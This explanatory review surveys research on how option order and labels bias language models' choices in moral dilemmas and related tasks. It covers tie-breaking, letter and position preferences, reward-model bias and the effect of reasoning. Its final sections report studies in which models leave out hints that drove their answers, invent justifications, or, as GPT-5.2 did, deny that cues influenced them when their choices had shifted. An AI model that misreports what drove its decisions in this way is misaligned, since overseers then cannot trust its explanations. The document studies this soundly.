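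GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning is the example of real robustness to option order. Huang counts 17 of the 18 dilemmas as near-ties for this model, so an order effect could easily have appeared. The estimate of m for position was 0.003, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.04. Huang warns in the supplement that failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none, but this interval is narrow enough to exclude a position effect similar in size to Claude Haiku 4.5's.

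Gemini 3 Flash's decisiveness may be hiding a position effect, since only three of the dilemmas were close to a tie for this model. The fitted values for position, m = 0.024 and s = 0.064, imply probabilities of 59% and 41% at an exact tie. That is a pull of 0.18, although the model's measured average was only 0.03. Because m is so small, a preference of 0.2 would nearly remove the effect. Gemini 3 Flash is therefore the best candidate for a model in which order only breaks ties, though the estimate is fragile because it depends on so few dilemmas.

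It is unclear whether option order affects Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning when it has no clear preference. Its s is only 0.03, so its answers switch from one option to the other within a very narrow range around a tie. The average pull was close to zero, but the fit can't rule out a pull of up to about 0.13 towards the first answer at an exact tie. Resolving this would take more dilemmas whose options the model rates almost equally.

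### Being undecided doesn't create the pull

Comparing Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-5.4 mini shows the main weakness of the tie-breaking view. Without reasoning, each model was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas by Huang's count, and each model's ratings of the two actions differed by about 0.4 on average. Yet m for position was −0.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and practically zero for GPT-5.4 mini. A lack of firm preference lets order affect the choice, but something else must explain why a particular model favours a particular position. GPT-5.4 mini may settle close cases in another way, since with lettered answers it had a pull of 0.22 towards the affirmative verdict.

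The average rating gap of 0.4 also suggests that "near the tie" is imprecise. Huang's count evidently reflects both how mixed a model's answers were and how close its ratings were. On many of these dilemmas, both models rated one action clearly above the other.

In extreme cases, the view that order only breaks ties attributes indifference to models that show no other sign of it. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), models chose between options that differed in price and other features, and Llama 3.2 3B took the first option every time. The tie-breaking view implies that this model was indifferent to price and every other feature. The study's explanation, that the model was following a positional shortcut, is simpler.

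Averaged choices alone often can't show whether position only breaks ties or also overrides preferences. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which tested whether models prefer text written by other models, gives an example with invented numbers. A model takes the first text in 80% of cases whatever it contains, and chooses the model-written text 90% of the time in the other 20%. Averaged over both orders, it chooses the model-written text in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of cases. If the model is indifferent in the 80%, then 58% describes its preference fairly, but if position is overriding a preference in those cases, its true preference could be as strong as 90%.

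Real data can show gaps of a similar size. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined results of this kind and reports that Llama 3.1 70B chose model-written product descriptions in 63% of trials when those descriptions were its own. The share was 83% among items where it made the same choice in both orders. Separate ratings of the texts, like Huang's ratings of actions, would help to show how the model rated the texts in the items where its choice changed with the order.

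### A systematic rule adds up

How a model breaks ties matters even when it is indifferent. Suppose a hospital's software asks a model which of two patients should get a bed, and always lists the older patient first. Over 100 evenly matched pairs, a model that broke ties at random would choose the older patient about 50 times. A model that always took the first option would do so 100 times, and the invented model with m = 0.2 about 73 times. No single decision would be wrong by the model's own standard, but together they would favour older patients, though the model has no such preference and nobody chose that policy. Unbalanced Moral Machine scenarios produced false preferences in the same way.

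A fixed tie-breaking rule also makes indifference look like a firm preference. A model that broke ties at random would give different answers when a user repeated the question. Claude Opus 4.8 always answered "B" on one of Won and colleagues' dilemmas, so it would have seemed completely convinced to anyone who saw only one order.

The question format is partly responsible, because a model limited to "A" or "B" cannot answer that the options are equal. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when they compared values directly, and these made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers. But "depends" doesn't mean "equal", because a model that gives this answer may still have a firm preference in each specific set of circumstances.

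### Why dilemmas produce so many near-ties

Order effects that occur only near ties might be a small problem for most everyday questions, but they can affect many moral dilemmas, because writers of dilemmas deliberately give each option a serious drawback. In Huang's study, models were near a tie on anywhere from 3 to all 18 dilemmas, and on at least 9 in most configurations. Researchers also tend to choose hard dilemmas, since a question that every model answers the same way reveals little about how models differ. The dilemmas that are most informative about a model's values are therefore often the most exposed to order effects.

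The two options in a dilemma may also be hard to compare. In the trapdoor case, a model might have no common scale for weighing five deaths against the wrong of using a man as a tool. This would be a preferential gap rather than a tie, and a small change to the case can help distinguish the two. If the model is exactly indifferent when there are five workers on the track, adding a sixth should make it open the trapdoor in both orders. If its choice still follows the order with six or seven workers, it wasn't indifferent with five. Either the effect of position outweighs the value it places on one more life, or it has no stable ranking of the two acts. Huang kept the text of every story fixed, so that study can't show which of these explanations is right.

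## Why do order effects arise, and does reasoning before answering remove them?

Order effects probably have several causes. The best-supported one is a preference for certain answer tokens, such as the letter B, though most of the evidence for it comes from factual questions. Reasoning before answering greatly reduces the largest effects in recent Claude models, especially the preference for a letter. Smaller effects remain when the model is almost evenly split between the options, and models often answer without reasoning even when the settings request it.

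### A head start for some answer tokens

A model may favour one answer token before the content of the options has any influence. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that "A" might be more common than "D" in English text, so training on that text could make a model more likely to choose "A". Some models in that study avoided option D on questions about teaching, but D was always the last option, so they may have been avoiding the last position rather than the letter.

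Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the two explanations. They tested 20 models, all now obsolete, on multiple-choice questions about facts and common sense. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, LLaMA-30B answered 53.1% correctly with the options in their original order. Its accuracy rose to 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and fell to 41.2% when it was always D.

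The researchers then shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Because any letter could now appear in any position, a preference for one letter couldn't come from its place in the list. Next they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text, which left only the effect of position. To measure the bias, they calculated accuracy for each position the correct answer could occupy and took the standard deviation of those figures. A model without a preference would score close to zero. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU and on ARC, a set of science questions.

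| Prompt | Bias on MMLU | Bias on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the usual order | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to consider the shuffled options fairly | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Chain of thought | 4.5 | 3.4 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's bias hardly changed when the letters were out of order and almost disappeared without them, so the model was mostly choosing by letter rather than position. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because removing the letters also changes how the model has to answer. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, however, kept a pronounced position bias without letters. In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, the bias grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps because preferences for a letter and for a position had been cancelling each other out.

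Zheng and colleagues describe the bias as a prior that multiplies the model's view of the content. With two options, this becomes

odds of answering A = prior odds of A × odds from the content.

Suppose a model has prior odds of 60 to 40 in favour of the letter "A", before the content of the options has any influence. If the content favours neither action, the model chooses an action 60% of the time when it is labelled A and 40% when it is labelled B. If the content alone would lead the model to choose the action 90% of the time, it chooses it 93% of the time under A and 86% under B. The bias towards "A" is the same in both cases, but its effect shrinks from 20 percentage points to 7. This is the same curve as Huang's formula in the previous section, with m/s in place of the logarithm of the prior odds. A fixed bias towards one letter would therefore produce large order effects near a tie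 and small ones elsewhere, even if the model has no special rule for breaking ties.

Some models show a token preference on moral dilemmas too. Claude Opus 5's preference for B disappears when the labels are numbers. Claude Sonnet 5 favours the last answer about equally with letters and numbers, which a preference for one token can't explain. Huang also found that labels generally affect choices more when they more closely resemble the words "yes" and "no". In Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the effect was about 0.37 larger for real words than for arbitrary labels. A token's meaning therefore seems to matter, as well as how common it is.

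Training data alone doesn't explain which token a model prefers. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among LLaMA models of different sizes trained on the same text. On moral scenarios, Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-70b had very similar biases. They suggested that the models' shared training data or later training might be responsible, but left the cause open. Llama-2-7b, from the same family, kept its choice in 59.3% of high-ambiguity scenarios after a label swap, compared with 10.7% and 11.8% for the two larger models.

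### Reading from first to last

Order effects may also arise because models use early and late text unevenly. Most current language models process each token using only the text before it, so the first option can affect how they process the second, but not the reverse. The last option is also closest to the start of the answer.

For moral dilemmas, the evidence for this explanation is indirect. A simple tendency to rely on the most recent text should always favour the last option, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 leans towards the last option when answering with "yes" or "no" and towards the first when answering with plus or minus signs. Reading direction is the same in both formats, so it can't explain the difference alone. Huang's study measures only behaviour, so it doesn't show where inside a model these tendencies arise.

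Labels can also interact with position. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote their own multiple-choice questions. When the options had letters, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to make B the correct answer, while Gemini models favoured B and C. Without letters, models moved the correct answer towards the first position. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, where models answered questions instead of writing them, removing the letters usually reduced the bias. The tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that removing labels does not reliably remove position effects.

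### Position bias in reward models

After a language model's initial training on text, developers refine it in a stage called post-training. In one common method, a second model called a reward model scores possible replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward model scores an answer higher because of its place in a list, the language model could learn to favour that place.

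Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on factual, mathematical and reasoning questions, none of them moral dilemmas, and found position bias in all five. For each question, they put the correct answer in each of four positions and checked whether it received the highest score. The standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 percentage points on school maths questions and from 0.8 to 15.0 on MMLU.

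The most biased reward model, an older one based on DeBERTa, strongly favoured the last option. DeBERTa reads text in both directions, so strong position bias isn't limited to models that read only forwards. The other four reward models favoured the first option over the last. Position bias also appeared when the researchers listed the options in an ordinary sentence without letters. In that format, one of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, had a gap of 24.3 points between first and last place on maths questions, but no gap on a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

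Fein and colleagues then tried to remove information about position from inside the reward models. A network represents a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for answers at one position and subtracted the average for answers elsewhere. The difference gives a direction that represents the position. They removed the part of each activation that lay along it:

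h′ = h − (p · h)p

Here h is the original activation and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4), the part of h perpendicular to p. With several positions, the same step removes several directions.

On the maths questions, this reduced the DeBERTa model's spread from 27.7 to 4.3 points. The spread fell less in two other models, from 10.8 to 7.9 and from 7.8 to 6.4, and Skywork-Llama-8B didn't improve with lettered options. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Some of the bias therefore takes a simple form that researchers can remove with little loss of accuracy, but much of it remained in most of these models.

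Fein and colleagues did not examine whether language models learn the bias from such scores. One comparison on moral items, using only one small, old model, suggests that preference training isn't always the source. In Oh and Demberg's balanced Moral Machine scenarios, the OLMo version trained only on example answers already chose Case 2 almost every time, and further training on human preferences slightly weakened this bias.

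### What reasoning should fix

If a token preference causes an order effect, reasoning before answering should remove most of it. Once a model has written that it would refuse to help, that text makes the letter for refusing much more likely. If the text alone would give that letter a 99% probability, the 60–40 preference in the earlier example shifts the probability by less than one percentage point. But order could still affect which action the model favours in its reasoning, and the final letter would then match a choice that depended on the order.

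Zhou and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo fit this account fairly well. The table compares the model's average consistency across the three swaps with and without a chain of thought.

| Format | High ambiguity, direct answer | High ambiguity, chain of thought | Low ambiguity, direct answer | Low ambiguity, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 53.9% | 59.4% | 78.3% | 83.8% |
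| C and D | 68.8% | 71.0% | 43.0% | 87.3% |
| No labels | 71.6% | 70.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |

When the options in the high-ambiguity scenarios were labeled A and B, chain of thought raised consistency by only 5.5 points. It had a larger effect on the spread between the swaps, reducing the standard deviation from 14.1 to 5.5 points. A model that chooses by letter or line is consistent under one swap and inconsistent under the others, so the smaller spread suggests that GPT-3.5-turbo did this less. It still changed its choice about 40% of the time, apparently because its reasoning reached different conclusions in different versions. When the options had no labels, the model could not choose by letter, and chain of thought brought no improvement.

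Zheng and colleagues' results fit less well. Their table above shows that a chain of thought barely reduced the bias of the same model, GPT-3.5-turbo, on factual questions, although most of that bias came from the option letters. The model may have defaulted to one letter when its reasoning didn't settle the question.

When the options were labelled A and B, worked examples helped GPT-3.5-turbo more than reasoning did. But examples can replace one bias with another. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-30B avoided option C with no examples in the prompt but favoured it with five.

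### Reasoning in recent models

Huang ran seven models both without reasoning and with a setting that made at least some reasoning likely. In the table below, each arrow points from the result without reasoning to the result with it. The last column again combines the position and label pulls from the lettered questions.

| Model and setting | Median reasoning tokens, yes-no questions | Position pull, "yes" and "no" | Total pull, ordinary A-B list |
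|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, budget of 8,000 tokens | 611 | −0.33 → −0.15 | −0.20 → −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, budget of 8,000 tokens | 443 | −0.21 → −0.07 | −0.47 → −0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort | 570 | −0.13 → −0.02 | −0.09 → −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 181 | −0.09 → 0.02 | −0.24 → 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | 226 | 0.01 → 0.01 | −0.01 → −0.05 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 136 | −0.02 → 0.00 | 0.02 → −0.02 |
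| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 0 | −0.05 → −0.08 | −0.19 → −0.08 |

With reasoning, the position pull in yes-no questions fell in all four Claude models, and the interval for each change excludes zero. In the lettered list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest pull without reasoning, at 47 percentage points, which fell to 6 with reasoning. Most of that drop came from a weaker label effect, as the account above predicts. The pull towards B fell from 0.40 to 0.05 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and disappeared in Claude Opus 5. The Sonnet 4.5 figures without reasoning are less certain because they come from incomplete data.

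GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini had almost no order effect to remove, so a model can be robust to order without reasoning. Long reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote a median of 1,048 reasoning tokens on yes-no questions and still leaned slightly towards the first answer, by 0.05. In Himmelreich's results, o3-mini and o3, which also reason before answering, responded differently depending on the order of "yes" and "no", mainly in how often they refused.

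Reasoning can reduce one bias while leaving another in place, and it can also introduce a new one. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the position bias nearly vanished at maximum reasoning effort, but the bias towards the word "no" stayed at about 0.15. GPT-5.4 mini had no measurable preference between "yes" and "no" without reasoning, but it favoured "yes" by 0.18 at low effort and 0.10 at high effort.

### How much of the improvement comes from firmer preferences?

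Models often favored one option more strongly when they reasoned, which by itself makes order effects harder to see. Huang counted 18 dilemmas near a tie for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and 10 with it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count fell from 17 to 13.

Huang's fitted formula can estimate the pull at an exact tie. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the yes-no results imply that this pull weakened from −0.23 without reasoning to −0.15 with it, a much smaller improvement than in its average pull, which went from −0.21 to −0.07. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the pull at a tie weakened by about half with reasoning, from −0.43 to −0.22.

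Reasoning mainly narrowed the range of dilemmas in which position could decide the answer. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed a preference of about 0.44 on the stance scale to cancel its bias towards the last answer, compared with about 0.06 with reasoning. The formula is only an approximation, but these figures suggest that order can still affect the model's choice when it remains undecided after reasoning.

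### Requesting reasoning doesn't always produce it

At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning on 96.5% of Huang's calls, Claude Sonnet 5 on 99.1%, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 60.5%. A study comparing "no reasoning" with "low effort" in these models would therefore mostly compare two sets of immediate answers.

The results for GPT-5.6 Luna are weak evidence that reasoning makes a model more sensitive to order. Huang describes the model's biases as shifting towards position as the requested effort rises, because its preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22 while its position pull in yes-no questions grew from −0.05 to −0.08. But the interval for the change in position pull includes zero, and even at high effort the model wrote no reasoning on 62.4% of those yes-no calls. It skipped reasoning on only 20.5% of the lettered questions, and there its total pull fell by more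 than half.

Changing the reasoning setting can also alter the biases when the model doesn't reason. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning on any lettered question at low effort, yet its total pull was −0.46, compared with −0.29 when reasoning was off. Some of this difference may be chance. Huang's main results don't include a setting in which Claude Sonnet 5 regularly reasoned, so they can't show whether reasoning would reduce its large pull in lettered lists.

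A similar problem complicates the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, its position pull shrank from −0.13 to −0.06, and the interval for the change excludes zero. But the model typically used only seven tokens, which is hardly enough to weigh a dilemma. The provider also added 29 input tokens to every request when the budget was on. Huang doesn't establish whether these tokens affected the answers, but some of the improvement evidently came from something other than deliberation.

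The further fall to −0.02 at maximum effort may partly reflect when the answers were collected. Huang collected them about two weeks after the others, and the model's tendency to choose the last answer was already weakening over the summer. If the earlier estimate of that drift is right and the drift was steady, two weeks would account for about 0.03 of the total fall of 0.11. The strict program for reading answers also rejected many replies at this setting, though a more tolerant one gave a similar fall of 0.11 (interval 0.03 to 0.20).

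Reasoning can also change the moral view being measured. At high effort, the three GPT models rated harming someone or breaking a rule for the greater good more favourably, relative to the alternative, than they did without reasoning. The average shift on the stance scale was 0.10 for GPT-5.5 and 0.19 for each of the other two. The Claude models' average ratings showed no detectable shift. Turning on reasoning to reduce order effects in a GPT model may therefore make its answers steadier but also change the view they express.

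## Do the reasons models give reveal the effect of order, and do people do any better?

No published study appears to have tested whether models' justifications in moral dilemmas reveal the effect of option order. Related experiments suggest that they mostly don't. When an irrelevant cue changes a model's answer, its explanation often leaves the cue out, and a model that recognises the cue may still deny that it mattered. Similarly, when position influences people's choices, they explain them by praising what they chose, and people often defend choices they never made.

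### What a direct test would involve

A researcher would give a model each dilemma many times in both orders, starting a new conversation each time, and ask for a choice and a short justification. They would first count the justifications that mention the order, position or label of the options. They would then delete those mentions and give the texts to coders who don't know the order or the choice, and who mark which moral principles from a fixed list each text cites. Comparing the two orders would show whether the cited principles change along with the choice.

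Suppose that in the trapdoor case a model opens the trapdoor in 70 of 100 runs when that option comes first and in 40 of 100 when it comes second. Suppose also that it cites saving the most lives in 95% of its justifications for opening the trapdoor and in 5% of those for leaving it shut. Saving the most lives would appear in 68 of 100 justifications in the first order and 41 of 100 in the second. Anyone who read only one set would misjudge how much weight the model gives to the number of lives.

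A justification that leaves out order isn't always misleading. If coming first only ever makes an option more attractive, the model in this example would have opened the trapdoor in about 40 of those 70 runs even if that option had come second. In the other 30, it did so because of the order. A single run doesn't show which group it belongs to, and the model has no direct way of knowing either, because it sees only one order. A fair test would therefore compare rates over many runs instead of treating every justification that omits order as false.

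The coding also needs a baseline, because a model may cite different principles when it answers the same prompt twice. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) list ten principles that the coding could use, including harm, honesty, promise-keeping and justice. They asked people and models to judge short moral scenarios and select the principles behind each judgment. They measured agreement between two annotators as the number of principles both selected, divided by the number that at least one selected. If one picks harm and justice and the other picks harm and respect, their agreement is 1/3.

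On everyday moral scenarios, the average overlap was only 0.42 between human annotators and 0.69 between three leading models. The annotators gave their own reasons, so some of their disagreement was real. Coders who label a finished text should agree more often. Even so, a study that found different principles in the two orders would have to show that the principles differed more between orders than between repeated runs of the same order.

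### The closest existing experiment

The experiment most like the direct test concerns research methods rather than morality. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers and made a copy of each with one deliberate flaw. The typical description was about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of it. Models saw each of 1,858 pairs in both orders and were asked which design was sounder.

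Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. A pair it got right in only one order counts as half correct in the first score and wrong in the second, so the 23-point gap means that its choice changed with the order in about 46% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of pairs, and its choice changed in between about 16% and 20%.

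Ebadian and colleagues collected one answer per order, so some of these changes are random. But when a model was right in only one order, that order usually had the sound design first, and random changes wouldn't favour one order like that.

The models' arguments sometimes reversed too when the order changed. In one pair, the flawed design left certain failures out of a comparison. The model wrote that this "raises a red flag" when the sound design came first, but that it dealt with the issue "perfectly" when the flawed design came first. The trapdoor example shows the same pattern, but here one of the two arguments is wrong.

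Ebadian and colleagues also checked whether models that were right in only one order had guessed. They had Claude Opus 4.7 compare the explanation for each correct choice with a description of the planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92.0% of these cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%. The researchers conclude that these correct choices were usually not just luck.

The figures show that the explanations were usually good, but not that the stated reason produced the choice. The two designs typically differed by only about 20 words, so a model that picked the sound design because it came first, and then looked for a reason, would have found little to criticise in the other except the planted flaw. It would probably have written much the same explanation.

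Even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence when the sound design came second. The effect was strongest in the Claude Opus models and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five models still wrote longer reasoning when their confidence was the same in both orders, so order seems to have influenced how at least these models worked through the question.

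### Moral reasons before and after the choice

The moral dilemma studies provide weaker evidence, because none compares justifications across option orders. They do show how closely a model's stated reasons are related to its choices.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models 640 dilemmas about whom to save, based on the Moral Machine. Depending on which of two prompts they received, the models either reasoned step by step before choosing or chose first and then explained. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist (concerned with results, such as saving more lives) and eight deontological (concerned with duties, rights or fairness).

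| Average over all models | Reasons after the choice | Reasons before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share minus deontological share | 0.230 | 0.052 |
| Same measure, dilemmas about age | 0.576 | 0.364 |
| Same measure, dilemmas about gender | −0.003 | −0.143 |
| Tendency to save the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.641 | 0.792 |

Reasons written after the choice were about 62% consequentialist, compared with 53% for those written before it. According to the abstract, reasoning before the choice tends to favour deontological principles, but the overall average still leaned slightly consequentialist, and only some categories, such as gender, fell on the deontological side.

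The last row is harder to explain, because models that reasoned first saved the larger group more often but appealed less to consequences. The classification may be part of the explanation, because it counts equal respect for every life as deontological, and models that often cited this principle also tended to save more people. In addition, the measure of lives saved covers only dilemmas with groups of unequal size, while the measure of reasons covers all dilemmas.

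Samway and colleagues suspect that models that choose first rely on patterns from their training and then construct a justification. As support, they report that across models, typical reasons correlated more strongly with the tendency to save the larger group when the models reasoned first than when they chose first. Because this correlation is between models, it isn't evidence about individual choices. Reasoning first also changed many of the choices, so the reasons given before and after choosing are partly for different decisions.

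Models sometimes give reasons that argue against their own answer, which shouldn't happen if they simply write whatever supports the answer they have just given. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models from mid-2025 a set of 27 trolley problems, some of them absurd, and asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation. With no ethical theory in the prompt, they flagged about 8% of the explanations (roughly 30 of 378) as arguing against the answer. The rate was 5% when models were told to follow utilitarianism and 14% when they were told to follow deontology.

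Some of these conflicts may come from the wording of the questions. "Yes" always meant pulling the lever, but several of the scenarios, as printed in the paper, don't explain what the lever would do. One describes only a trolley heading towards the reader's worst enemy. A model could easily justify one action but give the answer that stood for the other. Ding and colleagues didn't reverse "yes" and "no", so their results can't show whether the order of the answers contributed.

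Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for a less obvious mismatch in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and classified the reasoning using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle stages social expectations and rules, and the highest abstract principles. About 86% of the responses fell in the two highest stages, compared with about 20% of human reasoning in the norms they cite.

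Reasons and choices were strongly associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers matched to lower stages. This is limited evidence of a disconnect between reasons and choices, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons rather than actions. For example, one person might refuse to steal a medicine because they fear prison, and another because they respect property as a universal right.

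The stage scores for each model's reasoning hardly varied across the dilemmas or the three prompt styles, and this uniformity matters more for order effects. If a model can discuss human dignity in almost any case, its doing so reveals little about why it chose one option over the other.

### Do models admit to being influenced?

In a classic 2023 test of whether models mention an irrelevant influence, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always A, followed by a new question. Kasat and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the models' explanations could misrepresent what had driven their answers. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models comparison questions in both directions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes said yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time.

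A more recent study suggests that giving models examples whose correct answers are all in the same position no longer has much effect on leading models. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each prompt began with three examples whose correct answer was always B. When B was wrong for the new question, the models chose it only 1 to 2% of the time. None of their explanations mentioned position, but the pattern had almost no influence for them to report.

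A direct hint had a much larger effect. When the prompt stated that a certain wrong answer was correct, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did. The researchers searched for mentions with a program that could miss subtle ones, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Since the models often failed to mention an explicit hint, there is little reason to expect them to report something as inconspicuous as list order.

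Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, went further and asked models about the influence. In their main task, models chose which of two groups to save, such as five young people or six old people. The researchers showed every comparison in both orders and added short cues, such as a claim that most people in a survey preferred one of the groups. Across this task and two others, cues moved choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. Sometimes a cue made models less likely to choose the group it favoured.

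After some of the choices, the researchers asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence its decision, and whether it had. In 78% of the trials where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had any effect. Nearly all of these trials came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 acknowledged the influence in 92% of a small number of trials, often saying that the cue had pushed it the other way.

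Some of the denials may have been correct. A cue that moves a choice from 40% to 55% changes the outcome in only about 15 of 100 runs, so in many of the runs where a model denied the cue's effect, it would have chosen the same option without it. The denials are still poor evidence that a cue had no effect, because GPT-5.2 usually denied the effect even where its choices had clearly shifted. Denials about option order would probably be even weaker evidence, because every list has to put something first, so order is less visibly an attempt to persuade than a survey claim is.

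The models' reasoning was somewhat more informative. When models rejected a cue in their reasoning, its median effect was zero, and when they accepted it, the effect was larger. But some cues had strong effects even when the models never mentioned them in their reasoning.

### Invented reasons, tipped decisions and slips

A model's justification could change with option order for at least three reasons. The model may choose for a non-moral reason, such as a preference for the letter B, and invent a moral reason afterwards. It may find the two options nearly equal, with good reasons on both sides, so that their order determines its choice. Its justification would then be true but would leave out the effect of order. Or it may reason its way to one option and give the other's label by mistake.

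Huang found that Claude Opus 5 prefers the letter B, and this preference must sometimes decide the model's choice. If the model gave a moral reason for such a choice, it would have to have invented that reason.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a made-up answer attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. The models were generally influenced more by answers presented as their own earlier judgments. The same tendency might shape the explanation a model gives after printing "B", since that really is its own earlier answer. The comparison is loose, because the study tested answers on a seven-point scale rather than justifications after a forced choice.

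Order effects are concentrated near ties, which fits the idea that position tips close decisions. In the trapdoor example, the model could be weighing both principles even though each justification mentions only one. This idea does not easily explain models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, in which position can outweigh a clear preference.

Models sometimes give reasons that contradict their choices. Blandfort and colleagues examined the reasoning models gave when, without any cue, they saved a group at least two people smaller than the other. In 11.4% of these cases, the main reason given was saving more lives. DeepSeek V3.2 produced 36 of the 38 contradictory texts and seems to have confused which option was which. The 11.4% doesn't measure how often models make this mistake overall, because the researchers selected only cases where the model had saved the smaller group.

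Slips produce a position or label effect only if they favour one place or one letter. If a model mixes up the letters equally often in both directions, its answers will be less consistent, but neither position will gain on average.

The following tests would help to distinguish the three explanations.

| Test | If the reasons are invented afterwards | If position tips a close decision | If the model prints the wrong label |
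|---|---|---|---|
| Another model guesses the choice from the justification, with the label hidden | It usually guesses correctly | It usually guesses correctly | It often guesses the other option |
| The researcher changes the fact that the justification relies on | The choice rarely changes | The choice often changes | The reasoning changes, but the label may still not match it |
| The model rates each action separately | Choices can follow order even when one action has a much higher rating | Choices follow order only when the ratings are close | Mistakes can occur whatever the ratings |

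*Think Before You Lie* used a version of the guessing test on dilemmas about honesty. The raters, also language models, read a model's reasoning and predicted its decision, which they were not shown. The instructions mentioned option A first for one rater and option B first for another, which helps guard against order effects in the raters. The study also found that more reasoning generally reduced the models' bias towards the last option. Running the guessing test separately for each option order would show how many of the remaining changes are slips.

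The test in the second row is harder to carry out. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried it on factual questions. A model read short profiles of several candidate answers, chose one, and named something missing from the profile of a candidate it had rejected. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death and asked again, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead didn't change its choice.

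The results were mixed. In one group of three small open models, adding the missing fact made the model more likely to choose the rejected candidate than adding the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The difference wasn't statistically significant in a second group of models, or in the first group when they had six candidates instead of four. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact, so at least some of the stated reasons misdescribed what the model had read.

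A moral version could start with runs in which the model opens the trapdoor and says it did so to save the most lives. The researcher would reduce the five workers to one and ask again with the options in the same order. A model that still opened the trapdoor would not be choosing for the reason it gave. If it left the trapdoor shut, that would prove little, because almost any reasonable view would favour the same change. A better test would be to alter the number of workers only slightly and check whether the choice changes more often in dilemmas where the model cites the number of lives than in those where it cites something else.

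### How people explain choices that position influenced

People also leave position out of the reasons they give. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts the best-known demonstration, a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings, and the pair on the far right was chosen almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. Instead, they described nonexistent differences between the stockings.

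The stockings are a cleaner test than any moral dilemma because they were identical, so there was no real difference to cite. In a dilemma, a person or a model can always find a true and relevant reason for either side, which makes an invented justification much harder to recognise. A researcher could run a similar test by asking a model to choose between two groups of people whose descriptions differ only in their names, then checking whether it claims a moral difference between them.

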